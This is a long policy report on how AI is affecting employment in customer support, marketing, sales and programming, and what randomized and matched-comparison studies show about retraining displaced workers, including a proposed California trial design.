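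Total claims could stay flat even if AI displaced more workers than the training system can handle. Highly exposed occupations produce about 50,000 claims a month, or 600,000 a year. If AI caused 1 percent of them, that would be 6,000 claims a year, nearly twice the largest number of office workers that the dislocated-worker money could train. These claims would not stand out in the tracker, because an extra 500 a month is about as much as the average moves in an ordinary month. Many of the people affected would find work without a course, but the flat total is still weak evidence that existing training money is enough.

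### Workers the tracker misses

Just over 25 percent of unemployed people applied for benefits in 2022, according to Fortune, compared with 58 percent of workers who lost their jobs in the six AI layoffs. But the unemployed also include people who quit, recent graduates and people returning to work after a long break, most of whom don't qualify. Some well-paid workers may not bother to apply, since California's maximum benefit of $450 a week would replace 13 percent of a programmer's $180,000 salary.

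For marketing, the most important gap in the employment data is freelancers, who do much of the field's writing and design work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of one online platform, where writing jobs fell 2 percent and writers' monthly earnings fell 5.2 percent within four months of ChatGPT's release. It also cites research that found a sharp drop in demand for freelance writing and translation, while demand for machine learning programming rose 24 percent.

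Graduates who have never had a job are missing from these data too, but household surveys include them. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the federal government's monthly survey to compare this summer's recent graduates with those of earlier summers, with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. They found no significant increase in unemployment. A wider measure, which also counts people who said they wanted a job but were not classed as unemployed, was nearly two percentage points higher but did not rise significantly either. These results are reassuring about unemployment, but they do not show whether graduates found work in their field, since a computer science graduate working in a shop counts as employed.

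### Customer support, marketing, sales and programming

Federal data cover each occupation separately, though with a long delay. In 2024, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) identified 18 occupations it expected AI to affect. The Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses* reported that employment in those occupations fell 0.2 percent in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose 0.8 percent. Excluding medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing along with health care, employment in the group fell 1.6 percent for the second year running.

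The Bureau of Labor Statistics added a broader classification in August 2026, described in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*. The agency ranked every occupation on five existing measures, three of what AI could do and two of what people use it for. It then took the middle rank of each set and sorted the occupations into four groups. According to TechInformed, 206 occupations are in the top group, "very high," including customer service representatives and web developers. The categories do not separate jobs that AI helps with from jobs it replaces. The three measures of what AI could do are based on AI no better than what existed in mid-2023, so they probably understate what it can now do in office work.

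Anthropic's ranking covers all four office occupations. Its scores, as reported by CBS News, are the percentage of an occupation's tasks that AI could speed up or help perform. The table compares these scores with national counts and projections from the federal government.

| Occupation | Recent change in jobs | Projected change | Anthropic's exposure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | Down 4.8%, May 2024 to May 2025 | −5%, 2025–35 | 70% |
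| Market research analysts and marketing specialists | Up 26.9%, 2019 to 2024 | +7%, 2024–34 | 65% |
| Sales representatives | Down 2.3%, May 2024 to May 2025 (wholesale and manufacturing, nontechnical) | −1.4%, 2025–35 (all sales jobs) | 63% |
| Computer programmers | Down 16%, May 2024 to May 2025 | −6%, 2024–34 | 75% |

**Customer support** has the clearest losses. The United States lost 130,180 customer service jobs in the year to May 2025, nearly as many as the another 141,800 BLS expects it to lose over the decade to 2035. The projected loss looks too small, since BLS itself expects better speech and language technology to let computers handle more customer contacts. The occupation still has roughly 2.6 million jobs, so many laid-off agents will be able to find another support job for now.

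**Marketing** has grown, unlike the other three occupations. An analysis by the Chicago Fed found that it grew by 26.9 percent over five years, while advertising sales agents declined by 24.9 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Market Research Analysts* put the occupation at 941,700 jobs in 2024 and projected 63,000 more by 2034. But this category combines people who plan campaigns with people who analyze customer data, and it leaves out most copywriters and designers. A marketer who mainly writes product descriptions has worse prospects than the figures for her job title suggest.

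**Sales** covers too many kinds of work for a single conclusion. Sales representatives for nontechnical wholesale and manufactured products lost 28,670 jobs in the year to May 2025. Employment of sales engineers, who need technical knowledge to sell complex products, fell 13.2 percent between May 2022 and May 2025, so expertise has not protected jobs much. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) attributes the expected decline across all sales jobs to online shopping as well as AI tools. Store assistants and people who sell business software therefore present different retraining problems, and AI accounts for more of the need to retrain the software sellers.

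**Programming** shrank fastest in the published figures. Two websites that republish federal data list 109,870 computer programmers in May 2024 (*Computer Programmers salary*) and 92,230 a year later (WageDex's *Computer Programmers Salary*). The federal survey pools several years of employers' answers, so annual changes in a small occupation are rough estimates. Some programmers may also be doing the same work under the title of software developer, which BLS counts separately. Software developers held about 1.7 million jobs in 2025, and BLS projects 10 percent growth by 2035.

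Economist Gad Levanon argues that AI can reduce the labor needed for routine programming and testing while creating demand for people who build, install and connect AI systems, so the losses don't show up in totals for technical jobs. This is plausible, but the new demand helps laid-off programmers only if employers will hire them for that work.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence that AI is already changing office employment comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analyzed data from ADP, the country's largest payroll software provider, on millions of American workers. They found no widespread displacement, but among people aged 22 to 25, employment in exposed occupations was 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. They found no comparable gap among experienced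 workers.

The 19 percent figure is the gap between young workers' employment in exposed and less exposed occupations, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Suppose that each group of occupations employed 100 young people in 2022. If the less exposed group had grown to 110 by June 2026, a 19 percent gap would put the exposed group at 89. That difference of 21 jobs would include 11 that disappeared and 10 that were never added.

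The gap had been about 15 percent in July 2025, and it comes mainly from reduced hiring, according to a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, 冷眸's *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (2026). A company that used to hire five junior programmers a year and now hires three has not laid anyone off, so it files no layoff notice and creates no dislocated workers. If the payroll researchers are right, programs for displaced workers miss much of AI's effect so far.

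California's tracker shows no unusual rise in the number of young people claiming benefits. Hyman and colleagues did not find this surprising, because young people are less likely to claim. The tracker therefore doesn't contradict the payroll study. Fairlie and Wu's result is a little harder to reconcile with that study, but both can be right if young people who miss out on jobs exposed to AI take other work.

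### AI, interest rates, over-hiring and offshoring

The first argument against AI as the main cause is timing. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and technology companies that had over-hired in the pandemic soon started cutting staff. The title of *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) summarizes this objection. Several studies using broader data have also found no effect on total employment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one from Denmark and one from the United States. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites another, which used the federal household survey and found no systematic difference in employment between more and less exposed occupations.

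Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems in their revision. They note that the gap narrows after controlling for education, that some of it began before generative AI was widely used, and that it is larger in ADP's records than in some national surveys. The results also depend more on the choice of statistical model once the researchers account for changes in each employer's overall hiring.

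The argument that AI caused the gap rests on how long the gap has lasted and where it appears. Over-hiring in 2021 should matter less every year, but the gap was still widening in mid-2026. In an earlier version of the study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that the declines were concentrated in occupations where AI automates tasks rather than helping people do them. The result held when they excluded technology firms, so a technology slump alone doesn't easily explain it. The age pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because companies short of money also tend to stop hiring beginners first.

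Offshoring is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, especially in customer support. Companies have moved call centers abroad for decades, and agents file the same unemployment claim whether their jobs go overseas or to a chatbot. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduate unemployment in 2026 was related to whether an occupation allows remote work, which would fit offshoring. The 2025 payroll results, however, still held when jobs that people can do remotely were excluded.

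AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in exposed occupations, though by less than 19 percent. The evidence that it has displaced large numbers of experienced office workers is much weaker. The cause of a job loss matters to the worker because it affects whether the old job will come back. A programmer who lost his job because of high interest rates may do better to keep looking than to spend a year on a course, since employers may hire again when borrowing gets cheaper. A support agent whose work went abroad or to AI can't count on a similar recovery in hiring.

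### What employers and workers report

Employers that adopt AI have so far been more likely to retrain staff than to lay them off, according to surveys by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics, reported in September 2025 that AI use among firms in its region had risen notably over the year, but very few had laid anyone off because of it. Some had scaled back hiring, and others had hired people who knew how to use AI. The 2024 survey had similar results. The firms expected more layoffs and less hiring ahead, particularly for workers with college degrees.

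These answers fit the payroll data well, because both suggest that AI affects hiring before it affects existing staff. But the latest survey came nine months before the cuts at Meta, and a survey of firms can miss the effect of a few very large employers. "Retraining" may also mean only an hour's instruction in a new tool, so a firm could truthfully report that it retrained its whole sales team and still not replace the people who leave.

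Workers' own accounts are consistent with this. Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers this summer. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) reports that about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while 9 percent credited AI with a promotion or other advancement. Three percent of the country's 170 million jobs would be about 5 million losses in three and a half years. But the estimate rests on fewer than 40 respondents, who may not know why their employer let them go, and others may have lost jobs to AI without realizing it.

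### Programming as a destination

A short coding course is now a much riskier choice for displaced workers than it used to be. For years, programming was the standard recommendation because it paid about twice the national median, employers were short of staff, and a person could learn the basics in a few months.

AI has improved most quickly at the work a beginner would do. In 2023, AI systems solved 4.4 percent of the problems in SWE-bench, a widely used test of software engineering, and a year later they solved 71.7 percent (Brynjolfsson et al., 2025). Models have become much more capable since. Computer programmers score highest in Anthropic's ranking, with AI able to help with three-quarters of their tasks. In *Computer Programmers*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects companies to automate repetitive programming and shift some of the more skilled work to software developers.

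Someone who finishes a coding course at 40 will also compete for the shrinking number of entry-level jobs, alongside laid-off programmers with ten years of experience. The payroll study measured its gap by age, so it does not show how older beginners fare.

The projected growth in software development is reason for some optimism, but it should be treated with caution. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) assumes that technology will improve at its historical pace and adjusts for AI only where it finds convincing evidence. The agency warns that if progress is much faster, its methods "are unlikely to yield reasonable results." BLS's *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* lists a bachelor's degree as the typical requirement for developers, and few training vouchers could pay for one. Moving into development or security may still be the best option for a programmer who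 already has a degree, but a former support agent would need several years of study, and the occupation may have changed completely by the time she graduates.

### Growing occupations within reach

The order calls for training to target growing industries and professions. California uses federal projections as an input to its own occupational projections, and EDD says it is working to combine the state's employment data with the new exposure measures. Until it does, the national figures below are a rough guide. Pay is the national median, and the figures marked "about" are from 2024. The last column gives judgments based on the tasks involved, except where the state or BLS has published a rating.

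| Occupation | Growth, 2025–35 | Median pay | Usual preparation | AI exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientist | 34.6% | $120,230 | Bachelor's degree | Probably high |
| Software developer | 10% | $135,980 | Bachelor's degree | High |
| Web developer | Nearly 4% | About $95,000 | Bachelor's degree | Very high |
| Physical therapist assistant | Among the ten fastest | About $65,000 | Two-year degree and a license | Probably low |
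| Psychiatric technician | Among the ten fastest | About $43,000 | A year or more and, in California, a license | Probably low |
| Solar panel installer | 36.5% | About $52,000 | Mostly training on the job | Probably low |

The jobs in the table that pay about as much as programming are also highly exposed to AI, while the ones that AI is less likely to affect pay much less. Support agents can therefore retrain without losing income far more easily than programmers can. Customer service representatives earned a median of $39,680 in May 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives*, so any job in the table would probably pay them more. A programmer who became a physical therapist assistant would study for two years and then earn about a third less.

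Health care is the most realistic direction for most support agents. BLS expects health care support jobs to grow 13.3 percent and health practitioner and technical jobs 8.0 percent, and it expects the two groups together to provide almost a third of all new jobs. Much of this growth will be in home care, which pays less than customer service. Long Beach's 18-month limit on vouchers also means they cannot cover all of a two-year degree.

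Some health care jobs that seem like natural choices for customer support agents are also exposed to AI. An agent could quickly learn to work as a medical secretary, and employment in that occupation is growing, but BLS included it among its original 18 occupations. Medical records specialists score 67 percent on Anthropic's measure, almost as high as customer service. An agent who moved into either job could be looking for work again in a few years. Jobs that involve touching or watching over patients are safer, and would suit agents who want that kind of work.

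IT support is another common suggestion for support agents, since they already know how to calm people and solve their problems. Computer support specialists earned a median of $62,890 in 2025, and some enter the field without a degree. But Anthropic gives computer user support a score of 47 percent, and employers that use AI to answer customers can also use it to answer staff. The job is a better choice if it includes setting up and repairing equipment.

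Solar installation has the fastest growth in the table but very few openings. BLS expects solar installers and wind turbine technicians together to gain fewer than 15,000 jobs nationwide by 2035. If California's 45 boards each sent 50 people a year into these trades, the trainees would fill all the new jobs in under seven years, even if no other state trained anyone. Job centers should check the number of openings as well as the growth rate before approving a course.

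Marketers and salespeople have fewer obvious occupations to move into. Market research analysts and marketing specialists earned a median of $76,950 in 2024, which is more than most jobs pay that a person can enter after a year's training. Many marketers and salespeople would do better to stay in their occupation and change industry. BLS projects growth of 9.8 percent in utilities and 8.6 percent in professional, scientific and technical services, and firms in those industries also need people to find customers. A software salesperson who moved to an electrical equipment supplier might need a few weeks of product training, which the new employer would normally provide.

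Information security is closer to a programmer's old job than anything in health care. The median salary is $129,180, and BLS expects companies to spend more on protecting their networks. Anthropic scores security analysts at 49 percent for exposure to AI, well below programmers but high enough to make a long course risky. A programmer could reduce that risk by applying for security jobs before enrolling and asking the employers who say no which qualification, if any, would have changed their minds.

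## What randomized trials of job training found

Training for a growing occupation helps a displaced worker only if it gets her into that occupation sooner, or at better pay, than she would have managed alone. Employment rates among people who finish training don't measure this benefit, because many of them would have found work anyway.

People who sign up for training also differ from those who don't. A laid-off support agent who visits two schools and sits three assessments is probably more determined than a colleague who never calls the job center, and might do better even if the course taught her nothing. People with good prospects often find a job before they apply, which can bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Random assignment addresses both biases. Researchers hold a lottery among applicants and compare everyone who won an offer of training with everyone who did not. With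 enough people, the two groups should be equally determined on average, so a lasting difference in earnings probably comes from the offer. Studies without a lottery usually can't adjust for determination because it is rarely recorded.

A before-and-after comparison can be misleading because it counts earnings gains that people would have made without training. *The Ready to Work Partnership Grant Evaluation* (Klerman, Herr and Martinson, 2022) followed applicants to four local programs for the long-term unemployed, which admitted people by lottery. In three of the four places, applicants who lost the lottery earned 23 to 46 percent more in the third year afterward than they had two years before applying. The economy was recovering, and most of them would have found work without the program.

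### The national trial of federally funded training

The Department of Labor commissioned a trial of the adult and dislocated-worker programs when they operated under the Workforce Investment Act (WIA), the law that WIOA replaced. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*, by the research company Mathematica, gives the main results. Mathematica and its partners picked 28 local areas at random, including Fresno County and Sacramento, so that the findings would represent the whole country. Between November 2011 and April 2013, they assigned more than 34,000 job seekers at over 200 job centers to one of three groups.

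All three groups could use the basic services, such as computers and job listings. The second and third groups could also get individual help from staff, including career counseling and skills assessments, but only the third could apply for training money. The restrictions lasted 15 months, and people could still find a course elsewhere.

| Group | Enrolled in any training within 30 months | Completed a course | Average earnings over 30 months (survey) | Average earnings over 36 months (employer records) |
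|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic services only | 34% | 22% | $36,079 | $44,664 |
| Basic services and staff help | 41% | 30% | $43,211 | $47,960 |
| Basic services, staff help and training money | 50% | 39% | $39,528 | $46,509 |

Access to training money did not raise earnings. People who had it earned $1,451 less over three years than people who had only staff help, according to employer records, and $3,684 less over 30 months, according to the survey. Neither difference was statistically significant, meaning chance could easily have produced it. Some shortfall at the start is normal because people work less while on a course. By the third year, the group with training money was earning $149 more a quarter, but this difference was not significant either.

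Staff help had better results. It raised earnings by $3,296, or 7 percent, in the employer records and by $7,133, or 20 percent, in the survey. The lower figure is safer to use because the records cover nearly everyone in the trial and don't depend on memory, though they miss self-employment. Even 7 percent is surprisingly large for an average of 27 extra minutes of one-on-one help, plus some workshops and assessments. The result in the records also didn't pass the stricter test Mathematica used to account for making several comparisons. Still, staff may have influenced people more than one would expect from so little time. Those who had staff help were more likely to earn a credential, even though they had to pay for the course themselves or find other funding.

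The results for dislocated workers are less clear. In the survey, those with access to training money earned slightly less in the last two quarters than those with only staff help. In the employer records they earned more, $5,900 a quarter compared with $5,374. Neither difference was statistically significant. Dislocated workers who had staff help reported earning $900 to $1,000 more a quarter toward the end of the survey period than those with basic services, but in the records they earned about $400 less in the final quarter, a difference that was not significant. The evidence that staff help has a lasting effect is stronger for the adult program, where the gain in the final quarter was about $500 and statistically significant.

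### How to read the null result

Many people in both groups of this trial took training, so its results don't show that training is useless. Of every 100 people with access to training money, 50 took a course, compared with 41 of every 100 without it. The comparison therefore depends largely on nine extra trainees per 100 people. If the course had raised the earnings of each of those nine by $1,000 a quarter, average quarterly earnings for the whole group would have risen by only $90, too little for the trial to distinguish from chance.

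Only 19 percent of trainees with access to vouchers paid the full cost of their course themselves, compared with more than a third of trainees in the other groups. Some vouchers therefore went to people who would have trained anyway. The vouchers saved these people money while they were out of work but did not make them more employable.

Mathematica estimates that the effect on a person who used the training money could be about three times the effect on the whole group. The third-year difference of $149 a quarter would then mean a gain of roughly $450 for each person who used the money, though the true figure could be zero or a loss. Among dislocated workers, those with access to the money earned $526 more a quarter, but the share who trained was only 11 percentage points higher. If the whole difference came from the extra trainees, each would have gained nearly $4,800 a quarter. A short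 course is very unlikely to almost double a person's pay, so much of the difference is probably chance.

The null result is good evidence that adding voucher money to a system where people can already find courses would not produce a large average gain within three years, but it is much weaker evidence about any particular course. A longer follow-up might have found some benefit, but the typical trainee finished about eight months after the lottery, so most had more than two years to benefit from the training.

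Conditions have also changed since then. The national unemployment rate was about 8 percent in 2012, when most people joined the trial, and funding for the two programs was at its lowest in more than a decade. Mathematica nonetheless expects the findings to apply under WIOA, because the services and the people using them are similar. For the four office occupations, the mix of participants is a bigger problem than the trial's age. The trial included people much like today's support agents but few like today's programmers. Only 18 percent of the dislocated workers had a bachelor's degree or higher, and those with recent jobs had last earned an average of $15.65 an hour in 2012 dollars.

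### Programs built around an industry

Sector programs train people for jobs in an industry where employers are hiring. They screen applicants, teach the technical and social skills the jobs require, and help with problems that might make a trainee drop out. Several have produced gains that the national trial did not find. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomized trials of such programs for low-wage workers and found that earnings rose by 12 to 34 percent after training and that the gains lasted. For someone who would otherwise earn $30,000 a year, that is an extra $3,600 to $10,200 a year.

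The table lists the main programs in these trials and the industries they trained people for, according to the research organization MDRC. The last column is a judgment about how well each field would suit a displaced office worker now.

| Program | Trained for | Suitability for a displaced office worker |
|---|---|---|
| Per Scholas (tested in two trials) | Information technology (IT) | Familiar work, but AI now affects many entry-level jobs |
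| Year Up | IT and financial operations | Similar, and designed for young adults |
| Project QUEST | Health care | Good for support agents; a large pay cut for most programmers |
| Jewish Vocational Service, Boston | Health care and accounting | Health care looks safer than accounting |
| Wisconsin Regional Training Partnership | Health care, construction and manufacturing | Possible for people willing to leave office work |
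| Towards Employment | Health care and manufacturing | Possible for people willing to leave office work |
| Madison Strategies Group | Transportation and manufacturing | Possible for people willing to leave office work |
| St. Nicks Alliance | Environmental remediation | Few obvious uses for office experience |

Per Scholas and the last three programs in the table took part in the WorkAdvance trial. *Encouraging Evidence on a Sector-Focused Advancement Strategy* (Hendra, Greenberg and colleagues, 2016) reports the trial's two-year results. Public/Private Ventures' *Tuning In to Local Labor Markets* covers an earlier trial of three programs, Per Scholas and the ones in Boston and Wisconsin. Mathematica cites both trials as evidence that training works when programs work closely with employers to develop it.

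The benefits of a sector program can also exceed its costs. Abt Global (2021) calculated that a program for young adults had generated $1.66 in net benefits to society for every dollar spent within five years. A mid-career office worker would have fewer working years left to benefit and would probably give up more pay while training.

### Why the sector programs did better

The best-supported explanation is that the programs that raised earnings did so by changing where people worked. Katz and colleagues studied WorkAdvance in detail and found that participants earned more because they got higher-wage jobs in better-paid industries and occupations. In the national trial, people with access to training money ended up in much the same occupations as people without it, most often as health aides, shop workers, clerks, drivers and warehouse workers. Among those with jobs, people with access to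 the money earned $13.76 an hour and people without it earned $14.30, close to the $14.06 that participants had averaged before the trial.

Ties to employers probably made that change possible. Program staff who know what a hospital or an IT department looks for can teach it, and can persuade a manager to interview graduates. In the national trial, people used vouchers to choose from a list of approved courses. Among those with access to the money who trained for a specific occupation, only 41 percent found a job in it. Truck driving was more common among trainees with access to the money than among those without it, which suggests that the vouchers steered people toward short, easily approved courses.

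Support during the course may also matter. About one in five trainees with access to WIA money left a course without finishing, some because they had found a job and others because of illness, pregnancy, money or logistics. Only around 20 percent of all people with access to WIA money received help with expenses such as transportation or child care, and the amounts were low. Better support could have helped some trainees finish, though those who left for good jobs didn't need it.

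Screening is harder to interpret. A sector program may turn away applicants who read poorly, have no interest in the field or seem unlikely to finish. If researchers hold the lottery after screening, the screening cannot create a false gain, because both winners and losers have passed it. But the result applies only to people who would pass the screening. A job center that opened the same course to everyone should expect a smaller average gain and more dropouts, and employers might become less willing to interview its graduates.

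These comparisons can't show how much each feature contributed, because the programs offered them together. Part of the gap between the two sets of results may also come from differences in the training available to the control groups. The national trial compared people who had access to training money with others who often found a course anyway. A control group is less likely to find a substitute for a distinctive sector program, so that program's trial may measure a larger difference in training. California's high road partnerships also emphasize employers, but that feature alone might not reproduce the gains.

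### A trial with office workers

The sector trials mostly enrolled low-wage workers. J-PAL, a research center that promotes randomized trials, summarized the Katz review in *Sectoral employment programs as a path to quality jobs* (2022), which lists how to support displaced workers among the open questions. Evidence from a California program partly answers that question.

Jewish Vocational Service (JVS), a San Francisco nonprofit, was one of the four organizations in the Ready to Work trial. It offered courses in digital marketing, business administration and managing Salesforce, software that many sales teams use. A job center might now suggest similar courses to a laid-off marketer or salesperson. JVS later added a two-week job-search program. Participants across the four organizations averaged 45 years old, and 44 to 79 percent had at least a bachelor's degree, depending on the site. Grant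 costs at JVS were $6,358 per person served, less than the usual cap on a voucher in Long Beach.

Klerman and colleagues randomly assigned 993 JVS applicants to receive an offer from the program or not, then compared the two groups' earnings one to two and a half years later. Both groups earned roughly $10,000 a quarter. Those with an offer earned about $500 more, but the difference was not statistically significant. The plausible range ran from a loss of $597 to a gain of $1,617 a quarter. That includes a 12 percent gain (about $1,160), the low end for sector programs, but excludes a 34 percent gain (about $3,300).

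The other three organizations did no better. In Maryland, people offered a place earned 11 percent less than the control group, although the evidence for real harm is weak. In Rochester, New York, and around Portland, Oregon, the two groups earned about the same. The researchers also pooled all four sites, which gave them enough data to detect an average gain of around $700 a quarter, or 8 percent of what the control groups earned, but they still found none. If these programs had matched even the weaker sector programs, the pooled analysis would probably have shown it. The researchers chose the four partly because they looked strong, so the average effect across all 24 grant recipients was probably smaller.

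One likely reason is that the control group found plenty of help elsewhere. An offer from JVS added only about six weeks of occupational training, and two of the other programs did not clearly increase the amount of training people received. Unemployment was also falling to some of the lowest rates on record, which made it easier to find a job without a program. In a weaker market for office work, the same courses might have helped more, or they might have helped less because graduates would have competed for fewer openings.

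The earnings data leave out self-employment and contract work, which are common in technology and marketing. If the digital marketing course helped some participants become successful freelancers, the trial would not have counted their freelance income.

Experienced office workers may also gain less than the people in the sector trials, because those programs raised pay by moving people into better-paid industries, where many programmers and software salespeople already worked. Support agents, who typically earn less, have more in common with the trial participants and could gain more. The JVS results support this slightly, with weak evidence that participants who were younger, less educated or female gained more.

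The choice of industry now matters more, even for support agents. Per Scholas and Year Up placed people in entry-level technology jobs when employers wanted beginners, but hiring of young people in AI-exposed occupations has since lagged. The health care programs are a better guide to what retraining could achieve now, because most of their graduates' work is still hard to automate. All these results predate ChatGPT, so they cannot show whether learning to use AI tools helps a displaced worker.

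### What a California trial would have to measure

California could build a randomized trial into its own programs without training fewer people, because local boards already run out of training money. If a board has 140 vouchers and 300 eligible applicants, drawing names is at least as fair as serving whoever applied first.

The most useful trial would give three groups good job-search help. The first would get only that help, the second would also get an ordinary voucher, and the third would also get a place on a program that local employers had helped to design. Comparing the first two groups would show whether a voucher adds anything to competent help from staff, which is still uncertain. Comparing the third with the first would show whether sector programs work for people with office experience. LWDA would need these comparisons to judge whether its programs are "fit for purpose," because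 graduates' employment rates alone don't show what difference a program made.

The main difficulty is the number of people a trial needs. The Ready to Work researchers calculated that a trial with 1,000 people can reliably detect a gain of $1,400 a quarter. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many people. A $7,500 course would repay its price in five years if it raised earnings by $375 a quarter, ignoring the wages people lose while they study. A trial would need about 14,000 people to detect an average gain of that size. If only half of the people offered a course took one because of the offer, the average gain would halve and the trial would need about 56,000 people.

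California's dislocated-worker money would train perhaps 1,600 people a year from the four office occupations, at $7,500 each. Two years of trainees and an equal number of controls would make a trial of 6,400 people, enough to detect an earnings gain of about $550 a quarter. A trial with many programmers would be less precise because their pay varies widely. The state could instead enroll dislocated workers from every occupation and accept less precise estimates for office workers. It could also test a more ambitious program, since a larger gain is easier to detect.

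Apart from earnings, the researchers would need to record several things that the existing performance reports leave out or blur:

- **Training in both groups, whoever pays for it.** Without this, a null result could mean that the course failed or that the control group took a similar one.
- **Old occupation and old pay.** With these, researchers could report results separately for support agents and programmers.
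- **Contract work and jobs in other states.** EDD's wage records would miss both, so the trial would need a survey or tax data.
- **The new occupation and its exposure to AI.** A course that leads to another shrinking job may look good for a year.
- **The full cost.** This includes staff time, extra weeks of unemployment benefits and the wages that people give up while they study.

The trial should follow people for at least three years, and preferably five, because first-year results mostly reflect the earnings people lose while in class. Even then, if a graduate gets a job that would otherwise have gone to someone outside the trial, the results would include the graduate's gain but not the other person's loss. Researchers could check for this by offering many more training places in some local areas than in others and comparing employment across whole areas.

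A California trial would take years to produce results. The Department of Labor awarded the first Ready to Work grants in 2014, and the final report came out in 2022. California could move faster because EDD already holds quarterly wage records, but a trial that enrolled people throughout 2027 could not report three years of earnings until about 2031. Officials would want an earlier sign of success, but certificates would be an unreliable one. In three of the four Ready to Work programs, being offered a place raised the share of people who earned a credential by 10 to 22 percentage points without any detectable lasting gain in earnings. A better early measure would be the share of graduates working in their field of training six months after the course. The 2022 state law on tracking trainees already requires California's labor agencies to collect that information, but only if the Legislature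 funds it.

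## What comparisons of trainees with similar workers found

The best evidence so far on retraining people from AI-exposed jobs comes from studies that compare trainees with people who had similar jobs and backgrounds but did not train. These studies did not assign people to training by lottery. They treat the difference in later pay as the effect of training, and most find larger gains than the national trial did.

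### Trainees from AI-exposed jobs

The closest evidence comes from a national study, *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025). The study uses federal records of people who left training under WIOA or its predecessor between 2012 and 2023. The records cover earnings for three quarters before the program and three quarters after it. For some people, the records also show their previous occupation, the one they aimed for and the one they got.

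The researchers matched 108,215 periods of training with periods in which someone received only job-search help. Both people in a pair left their program in the same calendar year, came from the same broad group of occupations and had a similar level of AI exposure. Within those limits, they picked the closest match on age, sex, race, education, location and a few other characteristics.

Trainees and the workers they were paired with had earned nearly the same before the program, even though they were not matched on past earnings. Among people from exposed jobs, the average difference was $80 a quarter. This is a useful check because, if trainees' pay had recently dropped further than their partners', an ordinary recovery would look like a benefit of the course.

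The headline earnings results use a measure of exposure from 2017, well before ChatGPT. Raters judged how suitable each work activity was for machine learning, and each occupation received an average score between 1 and 5. Occupations above the median count as highly exposed, but the scores are close together, so occupations just above and just below the median can be very similar. Customer service representatives were the largest group of trainees from the most exposed fifth of occupations, followed by cashiers and office clerks. A second, newer measure resembles the potential exposure score in California's tracker.

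All four groups in the table earned more after training than the similar workers they were matched with. The amounts are in 2010 dollars and would be about one and a half times as large in today's dollars.

| Trainees | Earnings per quarter before the program | Gain per quarter over matched partners | Gain as a share of earlier earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| From more exposed occupations | $10,949 | $1,466 | 13.4% |
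| From less exposed occupations | $9,680 | $1,945 | 20.1% |
| Aiming for more exposed occupations | $11,530 | $1,039 | 9.0% |
| Aiming for less exposed occupations | $9,340 | $2,272 | 24.3% |

The paper reports that people who aimed for AI-exposed work gained 29 percent less, but this compares two groups that were defined differently. The lower figure, $1,039, is the gain for everyone who aimed for exposed work, whatever job they had left. The higher figure, $1,466, is the gain for everyone who had left exposed work, whatever they aimed for. When the groups are compared by aim, people who aimed for exposed work gained 54 percent less than people who aimed for less exposed work. Part of that difference may be because the first group already earned more and had less room to improve.

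Hyman and colleagues also estimate that 25 to 40 percent of occupations are "AI retrainable," meaning that people who leave them tend to move into more exposed work and earn more, compared with their matched partners. But even if training had no effect, roughly a quarter of trainees would do both by chance, since about half would earn more than their partners and about half would end up in more exposed work. Among trainees from exposed jobs, 26 percent did both.

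Computing was one of three occupational groups out of 23 whose trainees typically moved into work more exposed to AI than similar workers did. Office support, whose largest occupation was customer service representative, ranked 22nd on this measure. Former customer service representatives tended to find more physical work, such as driving trucks or moving goods. This may not be a bad outcome for them, because people who aimed for less exposed jobs gained the most.

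### The revised results

A later version of *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, which adds data for 2024, finds that people from highly exposed occupations gained about $900 a quarter before 2020 and $2,900 by 2022–24. People from less exposed occupations had high gains throughout.

In the August 2025 version, the researchers attributed the recent gains to the tight labor market, in which employers short of staff consider people they would otherwise overlook and a certificate helps those people stand out. In the revision, they attribute the gains mainly to moves into less exposed occupations and, to a lesser extent, to the growth of courses that teach skills that complement AI. The difference matters to a support agent laid off this winter because gains that depended on a staff shortage could disappear when hiring slows, while gains from leaving exposed work should last longer.

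The gain is a difference between two groups, so it would also grow if untrained people from exposed jobs started doing worse. In that case, training would mostly prevent a loss. That would still be a good reason to train, but trainees should not expect to earn more than they did in their old jobs.

### Who is missing from the sample

The 2025 version includes only people who had earnings in all six quarters it observed. This leaves out anyone who finished a course and found no work, and anyone who searched for a job and failed. The restriction hides some of the benefit if training helped more people into work, and hides the harm if some courses left people unemployed. The researchers got nearly identical gains when they repeated the analysis with quarters of zero earnings included, so this is probably not a serious problem.

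The same rule has a bigger effect on who got into the study. A programmer who lived on savings for six months before going to a job center would be left out, because he would have had a quarter with no pay. Among trainees from exposed occupations, 30 percent were still working when they entered, compared with 20 percent of the workers they were matched with. Some may have kept those jobs throughout, which would make training look better than it was.

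Only 22 percent of training periods had occupation codes, because some states and local boards don't report them. Trainees with codes were similar to the rest in age, sex and education, though more of them were dislocated workers. But places that keep careful records may also run better courses, in which case the estimated gains would be too high for the country as a whole.

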